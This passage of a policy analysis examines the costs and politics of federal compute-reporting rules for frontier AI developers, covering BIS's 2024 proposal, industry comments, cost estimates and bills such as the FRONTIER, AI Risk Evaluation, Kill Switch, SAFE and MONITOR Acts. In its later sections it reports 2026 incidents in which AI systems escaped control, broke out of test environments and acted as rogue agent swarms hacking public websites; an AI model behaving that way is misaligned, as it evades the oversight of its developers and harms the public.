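Three trade associations thought BIS's estimate that reporting would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each, was too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) states that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that answering would require input from lawyers and from the teams that manage computing clusters, build and test models, and forecast customer demand. None of the three gave its own estimate.

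Reporting would not cost much even if BIS's estimate of the cost were far too low. Suppose an hour of staff time costs $200 and each company spends $500 million a year to train one model.

| Hours per company per year | Cost per company | Share of the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 333 (BIS's estimate) | $67,000 | 0.013% |
| 3,330 (ten times as many) | $670,000 | 0.13% |
| 33,300 (a hundred times as many) | $6.7 million | 1.3% |

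In the last case, each company would have 16 people working full time on reports. That would be a nuisance for the company, but it would hardly determine which country leads.

The trade associations asked BIS to reduce reporting rather than eliminate it. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. CCIA also asked BIS to give companies 60 days to answer questions instead of 30, and to let them confirm that an activity was continuing without describing it again. BIS had written that a company with no changes could say so, but CCIA found the rule unclear about this.

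The AI developers objected even less. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, found that Anthropic and OpenAI asked for changes but that no leading laboratory opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year and have more time to answer. This is fairly good evidence that the leading companies did not expect reporting to make them lose their lead. It is weaker evidence about smaller ones, since a large developer may not mind a rule that its competitors would find harder to follow.

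### Scott Alexander's estimate of 1 to 2 percent

The blogger Scott Alexander has estimated the cost of AI safety rules more generally. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander looks at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They ask the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government if so. The estimate has five steps:

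1. America has about ten times as much computing power as China, which is worth a lead of one to two years.
2. Two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so it might spend $25 million.
3. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth.
4. People who work at AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent.
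5. The next set of demands, including outside audits and location checks for chips, might add another 1 percent. The same budget would then buy a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times.

The training cost in the third step is doubtful because it is far above the hundreds of millions of dollars that the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* gives for a frontier model. If a training run costs $500 million, $25 million of testing adds 5 percent, not counting any delay. Alexander could reply that a company's whole development budget is a better comparison, because the company tests several models and runs many experiments for each one it releases. For a developer that spends $10 billion over three years, $25 million a year is 0.75 percent of the budget.

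The 1 percent figure also comes from informal conversations, and the demands have grown since then. The limits on capability growth that Hashim and colleagues describe in the SAFE AI Act could cost far more than another round of audits.

Alexander considers what would happen if the estimate were ten times too low and Congress passed ten such rules. One rule that added 10 percent to training costs would reduce the advantage from 10 to about 9.1. Ten of them would together double training costs and halve the advantage. Alexander argues that export policy matters much more. The Institute for Progress projected that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

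Reporting computing power should cost less than the rules Alexander priced, because a company can report a cluster without testing a model. Alexander's estimate is therefore more useful as a generous upper figure for the cost of reporting than as a forecast of what the 2026 bills would cost.

### Delay to training or release

The best criticism of Alexander's estimate is that money is a poor measure of delay. If a tenfold compute advantage gives American companies a lead of one to two years, reducing that advantage from 10 to 9.8 times shortens the lead by only three to six days. A rule that held up every model for 30 days would shorten it by five to nine times as much, even if it added nothing to the training budget.

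America's lead in finished models may also be shorter than its lead in computing power. In November 2026, two House committees cited a Chinese model that could build cyberattack tools about as well as one that Anthropic, five months earlier, had judged too dangerous to release. If the lead were only five months, a 30-day delay would use up a fifth of it.

The 2024 rule would have let a developer start training on schedule, even while BIS was still asking questions. Under Trump's voluntary framework, a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. A legislator who supports that framework, as Hawley does, has already accepted more delay than a quarterly report would require.

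Reporting could still slow a company indirectly. The proposed rule counted fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as training. CCIA found the definition unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities. Bullock notes that companies could have faced civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance. A cautious lawyer might therefore have delayed a training run until BIS explained whether the rule covered it. Clearer definitions would remove most of this risk.

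Flynn, testifying for a technology trade association, warned senators that a rule on AI models also affects how cloud companies divide computing power among customers and plan new data centers. The concern is justified for rules that stop or delay training, but a report that only describes a training run gives a cloud company little reason to change its plans.

### Trade secrets in government files

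A competitor who saw a notice of a large training run could learn roughly when to expect a new model and how much computing power went into it. The later answers, on security and test results, would be even more sensitive. CCIA and the Chamber wanted BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether it would. CCIA and SIIA also asked BIS to collect less data and to use something safer than email. SIIA pointed out that if a company emailed an encrypted file and then its password, anyone who got into the mailbox would have both.

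A central file of companies' reports would be a target for spies, and a leak to China would reduce the American lead. For a China hawk, that danger counts for more than ordinary commercial confidentiality, because a leak to another American developer could hurt the company that filed the report but would leave the national lead about where it is.

OpenAI asked BIS to use the information only to make sure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. IAPS, a think tank that wanted BIS to collect more, recommended clear criteria for passing safety and security information to other bodies. Sharing makes a warning more useful, since BIS does not defend power grids or hunt spies, but it also gives more people access to the confidential information.

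The associations' worry is reasonable, but they offered little evidence from experience. None of their three comments mentions a leak from BIS's January 2024 survey, which collected much the same information. The survey was less than nine months old at the time, though, and a leak might have gone unnoticed.

### Smaller companies and open-weight developers

SIIA worried that quarterly reports would burden start-ups, including those that want to work for national security agencies. BIS had already said that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, which for this purpose have at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees.

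Training costs support BIS's position, at least for now. At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million, or three times a small business's maximum revenue. But the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. After two doublings, the same run would cost about $35 million, which some small businesses could afford. BIS said in the Federal Register that it expected more companies to be covered over time, though updating the thresholds might limit the increase.

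Congress could also base thresholds on revenue and development spending. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, describes three tiers in the bill's original version. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to do basic reporting. A company that had earned over $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on development in the past three years would also need an outside auditor to confirm that it followed its own safety framework. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and development spending of $10 billion or more would need an outside organization to judge whether the framework was good enough. King notes that a company could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid the top tier because it had no revenue yet.

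Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, have a more specific complaint. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) agreed that data on the AI industry would help the government. But it objected to BIS asking who owned and possessed a model's weights, because open-source contributors often work informally and across borders. Once the weights are public, no one can list everyone who has them.

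This would have been a problem with one question more than with reporting itself. Whoever conducted the training run would have had to report, so the duty would not have covered a volunteer who made a small change to a published model. A run costing $139 million would also probably have a sponsor who knows who is in charge. BIS could have asked open-weight developers for only the publication date and how they protected the weights before then.

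The Center also wanted BIS to replace the compute threshold with one based on a model's performance. That would exempt weak models trained with a lot of compute. But a developer does not know how a model will perform before training it, so BIS would lose the advance notice.

### Whether reporting leads to licensing

A hawk might accept 333 hours of paperwork and still oppose reporting because it may lead to more regulation. Supporters of reporting have provided some evidence for this concern. Bullock called the 2024 rule "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models" and argued that more ambitious frameworks would need the information and expertise BIS would gain. The law firm Freshfields expected the reports to inform later regulation, including export controls.

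Other supporters asked for more before the first rule was final. Chaudhry (2024), writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, recommended expanded quarterly reports and a chip registry. Palisade Research wanted companies to report, within five days, major advances with imminent implications for national defense. BIS could have added questions without writing a new rule, because its list of topics was open-ended.

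By 2026 many advocates were openly asking for more than information. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. A Brookings article described an "emerging consensus" for audits and licensing.

Legislation has moved the same way. In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) lists the draft's main safety provisions as transparency, incident reports and outside audits, and complains that its enforcement powers were unclear. The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December all include some power to block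 dangerous models, and one would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would also license the organizations that assess developers, but this does not mean developers need a license for each model.

Legislators who read these bills as licensing, or something close to it, are therefore responding to a real threat. But members wrote the bills after the Mythos and Fable episode and several incidents in which AI systems escaped control. No federal reporting duty was in force at the time, so the powers to block models did not grow out of a working reporting system. A hawk can also support a bill that contains only reporting and vote against one that adds blocking powers.

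The government imposed its first license requirement on a frontier model in June 2026 without any reporting law. Two days later, Neil Chilson and Thierer called the action worse than an "FDA for AI" in the title of an essay, which Chilson (2026) cites in written House testimony. Bullock argues that the government was surprised and had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes. But Anthropic had told officials about the launch beforehand, so more reports might not have prevented the surprise. Still, refusing to require reports did not protect developers from licensing.

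Congress could pass a reporting law that bars officials from using it for licensing. Trump's June 2 order contains a similar ban for its voluntary framework, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to require a license anyway. Such a ban limits only the law or order that contains it. An expiration date would give opponents more protection, since Congress would have to vote again to keep the reporting requirement.

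A reporting law's effect on the chance of licensing could easily matter more than its paperwork. If licensing would delay each model by 90 days, a reporting law that raised the chance of licensing from 30 to 35 percent would add 4.5 days to the expected delay, about as much as Alexander's entire 2 percent. But Alexander also argues that modest rules could prevent a disaster and the overreaction that would follow it. If reporting instead lowered the chance to 25 percent, developers would save the same 4.5 days, though no one has good evidence for either number.

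### Export controls and the charge of inconsistency

China hawks already accept much larger costs to American companies when they restrict chip sales. In 2023 about three-quarters of the American semiconductor industry's sales were outside the United States, according to Flynn, and companies reinvest a significant part of that revenue at home. Blocking the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 would cost American companies up to $26 billion in sales, at $30,000 a chip. BIS's estimate of the time needed to comply with the reporting rule comes to $1 million a year for all the companies together, at $200 an hour. It seems inconsistent to accept the cost of restricting sales and call the cost of reporting a threat to American leadership.

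Alexander criticizes some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, for warning that the rules will help China while supporting chip sales to it. Some defend the sales by arguing that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. They drop this argument when Alexander asks whether strict safety rules would also make American developers more efficient.

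Neither charge applies to people who oppose both kinds of restriction. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that export controls also hold back innovation and hurt American businesses. Flynn's association supports more money for BIS but opposes the Chip Security Act, because it fears that government tracking would make foreign customers distrust American chips.

Hawks who support chip controls also have a good argument against reporting. They care about the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. A blocked sale reduces Nvidia's revenue but also keeps chips out of China, so the ratio may rise. Reporting burdens an American company without directly reducing China's computing power, so even a small burden lowers the ratio unless the government gets something useful in return.

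That answer defends the hawk against the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that reporting would do more harm than good. If reporting reduced American computing power by 2 percent, it would have to reduce China's by 2 percent, or about 37,000 H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, to keep the ratio between them the same. Even if BIS's estimate of the paperwork were ten times too low, the American loss would be about 0.13 percent, and stopping about 2,400 smuggled chips would offset it.

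Officials would probably find even fewer through reports on large clusters, because smugglers do not need large American clusters. The benefit would have to come from something else, such as protecting model weights. If a report led the FBI to a badly guarded site in time to prevent the theft of a $500 million model, the avoided loss would cover 50 years of paperwork at all 15 companies, even if the paperwork cost ten times BIS's estimate. If officials did nothing differently after receiving the reports, the hawk would be right to object to even $1 million a year.

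## What security-minded legislators have sponsored and voted for

Since 2024, several Republicans who take a hard line on China, or who have backed bills against Chinese theft, have sponsored legislation for federal oversight of American AI developers. Only one of these bills, from December 2024, comes close to the compute reporting that Biden ordered. Neither chamber of Congress has passed any of the oversight bills, but the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which covers foreign use of American chips, by a wide margin.

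### What counts as evidence of persuasion

An encouraging remark at a hearing is weak evidence that a senator has been persuaded, though advocates sometimes rely on it, because the senator risks nothing by making it and can drop it the next day. A stated reason for sponsoring a bill is a little better. A provision in the bill's text is better still, since someone had to draft it and companies may object to it. A recorded vote is stronger because opponents can use it in the next election. A law is the strongest evidence that an argument succeeded in Congress as a whole, though it is weaker evidence about any one member.

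A sponsor's stated reason for a bill may not be the real one. Sponsors write press releases to win over colleagues and voters, and competition with China appeals to both parties, so a legislator who mainly worries about jobs might still cite China first.

*Example: a press release and a provision*

Suppose an observer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an argument about China persuaded a senator to sponsor a bill. The senator's press release mentions China. If 90 percent of persuaded senators would mention it, and 60 percent of the others would too, the chance rises only to 43 percent. The observer then finds that the bill requires developers to name their foreign investors. If 50 percent of persuaded senators would include that provision, and only 10 percent of the others would, the chance rises to 79 percent.

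Even a vote shows only what a legislator supports. The best evidence that the security case changes minds would be a legislator who opposed compute reporting, heard that case and then voted for reporting. None of the legislators below clearly fits that description.

### Romney's bill of December 2024

Sen. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19. His cosponsors were Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. Reed then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Romney had been tough on China since long before the dispute over AI. In his 2012 presidential campaign, he promised to label the country a currency manipulator on his first day in office.

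The bill defined a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and it set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. Both numbers matched the thresholds for clusters and models in Biden's order. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have written reporting procedures under the bill's section on overseeing frontier models, advanced chips and cloud services.

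The senators identified those chips by their codes on the export control list. The office would therefore have overseen, in the United States, the same kinds of chips that Washington was trying to keep from China. It would also have had to coordinate with BIS. No later bill links export controls and domestic oversight so directly.

But the bill went well beyond reporting. The office would have reviewed models before release, and developers would have had to meet cybersecurity standards. Anyone who suspected that reporting leads to licensing could have pointed to this bill, which came close to combining the two.

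According to the bill's findings, which don't name China, terrorists or "adversarial nation state regimes" could use advanced AI to cause widespread harm. Under a separate passage on competition, the government should address extreme risks while making sure that American industry can keep "an advantage over foreign adversaries." The danger of misuse is the reason for the regulation, while American dominance, despite the bill's title, is mostly a reason to limit it.

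The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. It expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired. Two Republican senators had proposed to write into law much of Biden's order, which Trump revoked 32 days after the bill's introduction. Sponsoring a bill is a stronger commitment than making a remark, but the senators never had to defend this one in a vote.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

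Hawley is the clearest example of a China hawk who wants mandatory oversight at home. In January 2025, he introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China. On September 29, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to join an Energy Department testing program and could not release a model unless they complied. On request, they would have to hand over the model's code, training data, weights and details of its training. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

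The bill does not place companies under an ongoing duty to report clusters or planned training runs. An official could ask a developer how much compute a run used, but would first have to know that the developer existed. A company must join the program once it takes steps to start a large run, so a company that kept quiet would be breaking the law, but the government might not find out until the model was on sale.

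The bill instead addresses compute in a plan that the energy secretary would send to Congress within 360 days. The plan would have to outline proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing inputs and cloud use. Such monitoring would be much more intrusive than the reports Biden wanted, though the plan would only propose it. The plan would also have to recommend licensing requirements, and the program would have to develop options that include nationalizing the development of superintelligence. A hawk who fears that reporting is a first step toward government control could cite this bill to support that concern.

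The power to request weights also creates an espionage risk, because if the Energy Department took a copy, spies could steal the weights from either the department or the developer. However, the department has long experience guarding nuclear weapons secrets and might protect the weights better than their developer does.

The sponsors' reasons for the bill have shifted. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that a memo accompanying the bill cited loss of control and "weaponization by adversaries." The bill also defines an adverse incident to include weaponization by a foreign adversary. In a statement quoted by FedScoop, Hawley put national security alongside civil liberties and labor protections.

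A year later the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on the same bill, using a new argument taken from that summer's news. In the passage of their letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites had removed any doubt about the danger.

They had not gotten their vote when the House left for recess. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Ted Cruz, who favors light regulation of AI, chairs that committee.

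### The FRONTIER Act's list of developers and owners

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had challenged Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, among the sponsors. Obernolte may not have changed his view of reporting. He had objected that Congress never meant the 1950 law for this purpose, and a new statute answers that objection.

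The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training. BIS's proposal had left unclear how to count reinforcement learning. The act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.

The bill would also create a registry. A large developer, defined by revenue and spending, could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement each year. The statement would list the company's names, offices and contacts. A privately held developer would also have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or who did within the past five years. For a publicly traded developer, the requirement would cover only owners of 50 percent or more.

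*Example: an investor who drops off the statement*

Suppose a Chinese fund owns 6 percent of a private developer. The developer has to name the fund in its statement, and if the fund sold its stake, its name would stay there for five years. But if the developer goes public and the fund keeps its shares, the next statement can leave the fund out, because the threshold for listed companies is 50 percent. Officials could probably still find the fund in securities filings, since investors generally have to disclose stakes of more than 5 percent in a listed company.

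The bill's transparency and reporting duties do not require a developer to state the size or location of its clusters, or how many operations it plans to use. Officials would learn from the registry that a company had crossed 10^26 operations or begun a run meant to do so, but they would not learn this in advance, because the company would have up to 90 days to register after it first qualified.

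The text does address other parts of the security case. A developer would have to report unauthorized access to model weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. In the earlier example of a July theft, the analyst found the transfer on August 20, so the developer would have had to report it by August 23. Large developers would also have to explain publicly how they protect their weights and send the government a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Concern about China may have shaped the provision on weights, but California and New York already required incident reports, so the drafters may just have borrowed it.

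Obernolte said he wanted the bill to protect against catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep America "the global leader in AI," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Franklin stressed how few companies the bill would affect. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the number in the bill's top tier at roughly five. Trahan wanted Congress to act "before the next major incident," according to a statement on Capitol Releases. By September she was calling existing federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt," according to Whitford's *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (2026).

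LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is still talking with her but has not formally joined the new version. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, while the July bill's sponsors had advertised uniform national standards that would avoid differing state rules. If Obernolte has not joined because of that difference, his support depends more on how the bill treats state laws than on any argument about China.

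### Warner's bills on AI security and data centers

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed rewards for people who report chip smuggling and has two bills that relate to AI in the United States.

His Secure AI Act uses a definition based on capability, so it does not depend on a count of operations. His other bill, on data centers' electricity and water use, is closer to a report on compute than its subject suggests. A site at its 25-megawatt threshold can run about 18,000 H100s, less than a fifth of the number that made a cluster reportable under Biden's order.

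An official could use such figures to estimate a site's maximum computing power. But high electricity use alone wouldn't be enough to identify AI training, because a data center that streams films also uses a lot of electricity, and a yearly total would arrive after many training runs had finished. Judging by its subject, the bill is also probably mainly about local power and water, so a hawk's vote for it would be weak evidence that security arguments for reporting had worked.

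### The kill switch, MONITOR and SAFE bills

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The government could order a shutdown or restrictions. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving an OpenAI model. A company could meet the bill's central requirement, a working off switch, without disclosing how many chips it owns.

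Moran also cosponsored the Schiff–Banks bill on sharing threat information (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), so he was backing responses to both Chinese theft and a runaway American model at the same time. He has since given a third reason in a December op-ed for Transformer, arguing that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast.

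Adam Schiff used different arguments for different bills. Banks presented their joint bill as an answer to Chinese theft. Schiff's own MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, has no Republican sponsor. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had pointed to developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents."

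Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 with Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objects to companies writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments." Maloy argues that developers of the most powerful systems should show they have "done their homework" before the systems are widely used. She also likes that the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The announcement mentions national security once and does not mention China.

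Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills mentions no duty to report computing power in any of them. SAFE comes nearest, because it would let CAISI limit "inputs" such as compute, which CAISI could not do without measuring them. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could look at the machines. Both measures are far stronger than a quarterly report, and most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

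### Whether the incidents of 2026 moved Republicans instead

The 2026 sponsors may have been responding mainly to AI systems that had escaped control and to warnings from the people who build them, rather than to China. The order of events allows a rough test of this explanation.

Romney, Jerry Moran and Hawley put their names to bills before 2026, so that year's incidents cannot explain their support. Both bills mention foreign adversaries. This is the best evidence that a security argument reached Republicans without a crisis. But these senators worried that an enemy might misuse AI, which is not a reason to think that a list of clusters would reveal smuggled chips or stolen weights.

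Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, and sees it most clearly in Trump administration officials, who had dismissed AI's national-security risks for months. By July 23, Moran and Lieu had their kill switch bill ready in response to the OpenAI incident. Obernolte and Trahan had released the draft behind the FRONTIER Act in June, so Mythos may have influenced them more than the hack did.

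According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out. Solender found several new bipartisan efforts within about a week and wrote that the warnings had "breathed new life" into older ones. Lieu began promoting the kill switch bill again, and Hawley and Blumenthal sent their letter. The SAFE outline followed in November.

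The incidents explain Nathaniel Moran's and Maloy's positions better than concern about China does. Moran's bill directly followed one of the incidents, and the SAFE announcement cites them without mentioning China. Obernolte's motives are less clear. His July text includes provisions on ownership and stolen weights that a China hawk would want, but he has publicly argued for it mainly by citing catastrophic risk and the need for clear rules.

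The two explanations also overlap, because when AI agents hack public websites, it becomes easier to believe that an enemy could use such agents. A legislator may have heard the security argument in 2024, ignored it, and remembered it after the hack. Public statements cannot show how much the argument persuaded legislators and how much the hack did.

The incidents did not move many Republicans either. Of about 220 House Republicans, at least six have sponsored one of these bills or the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act since July. Solender observes that Congress now tends to pass large bipartisan laws after crises, and cites the $280 billion semiconductor and research law of 2022 as one example. That law also had a strong China argument behind it, but it mainly gave companies money, whereas a reporting law would require extra work from them.

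### Hawks who have not joined

Jim Banks, Tom Cotton, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar have led much of the effort to keep American chips from China. None of them is a lead sponsor of the domestic bills described here. This suggests that the security case has not made domestic oversight a priority for the legislators it should appeal to most, though they might still vote for the bills.

Banks's record is the most informative of the four. His bill with Schiff concerns security inside American AI companies, so he considers the domestic side of the issue relevant. But the bill's measures are voluntary, and he has not led a bill that would require companies to report to the government.

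Others have openly resisted new rules. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation." Johnson was Speaker when the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which mainly burdens access by foreigners.

Trump used China as an argument against regulation. In the post that Solender cites, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. An advocate who tells a Republican hawk that competition with China requires reporting has to overcome a simpler argument that starts from the same premise and comes from the leader of the hawk's party.

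### The export controls in the annual defense bill

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, so members often attach measures that might not pass alone. Negotiations over this year's bill include the Chip Security Act and the two other export-control bills that Sen. Tim Scott cleared on December 3. The package would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to the headline of Faisal's report.

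A provision included in the bill can still be removed, as the GAIN AI Act was from the previous year's bill. But Nvidia, which lobbied against that act, is in a much weaker position this time because of the Megaspeed scandal.

The three measures concern chips and buyers abroad, so an American company that keeps its chips in the United States would not have to report them. If the package becomes law, hawks will have used arguments about China to win a binding rule. No bill for domestic compute reporting has yet reached a floor vote.

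| Legislator | Measure | Argument used | Result by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Misuse by terrorists and hostile states | Expired in January 2025 |
| Josh Hawley | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Loss of control and weaponization by adversaries in 2025, rogue agents in 2026 | Referred to committee, not passed |
| Jay Obernolte | FRONTIER Act, July text | Catastrophic risk, clear rules and American leadership | In committee; he has not joined the revised version |
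| Nathaniel Moran | AI Kill Switch Act | Harm from AI systems that escape control | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |
| Celeste Maloy | SAFE AI Act | Developers should show their systems are safe | Discussion draft |
| Adam Schiff | MONITOR Act | Loss of control and dangerous AI development | Introduced in December 2026 without a Republican |
| Jim Banks | Schiff–Banks bill on threat information | Chinese theft of technology | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |
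| Mike Lawler | Remote Access Security Act | Chinese use of rented American chips | Passed the House 369–22 |
| Tom Cotton and Bill Huizenga | Chip Security Act | Chip smuggling to China | Cleared for the defense bill, not yet law |
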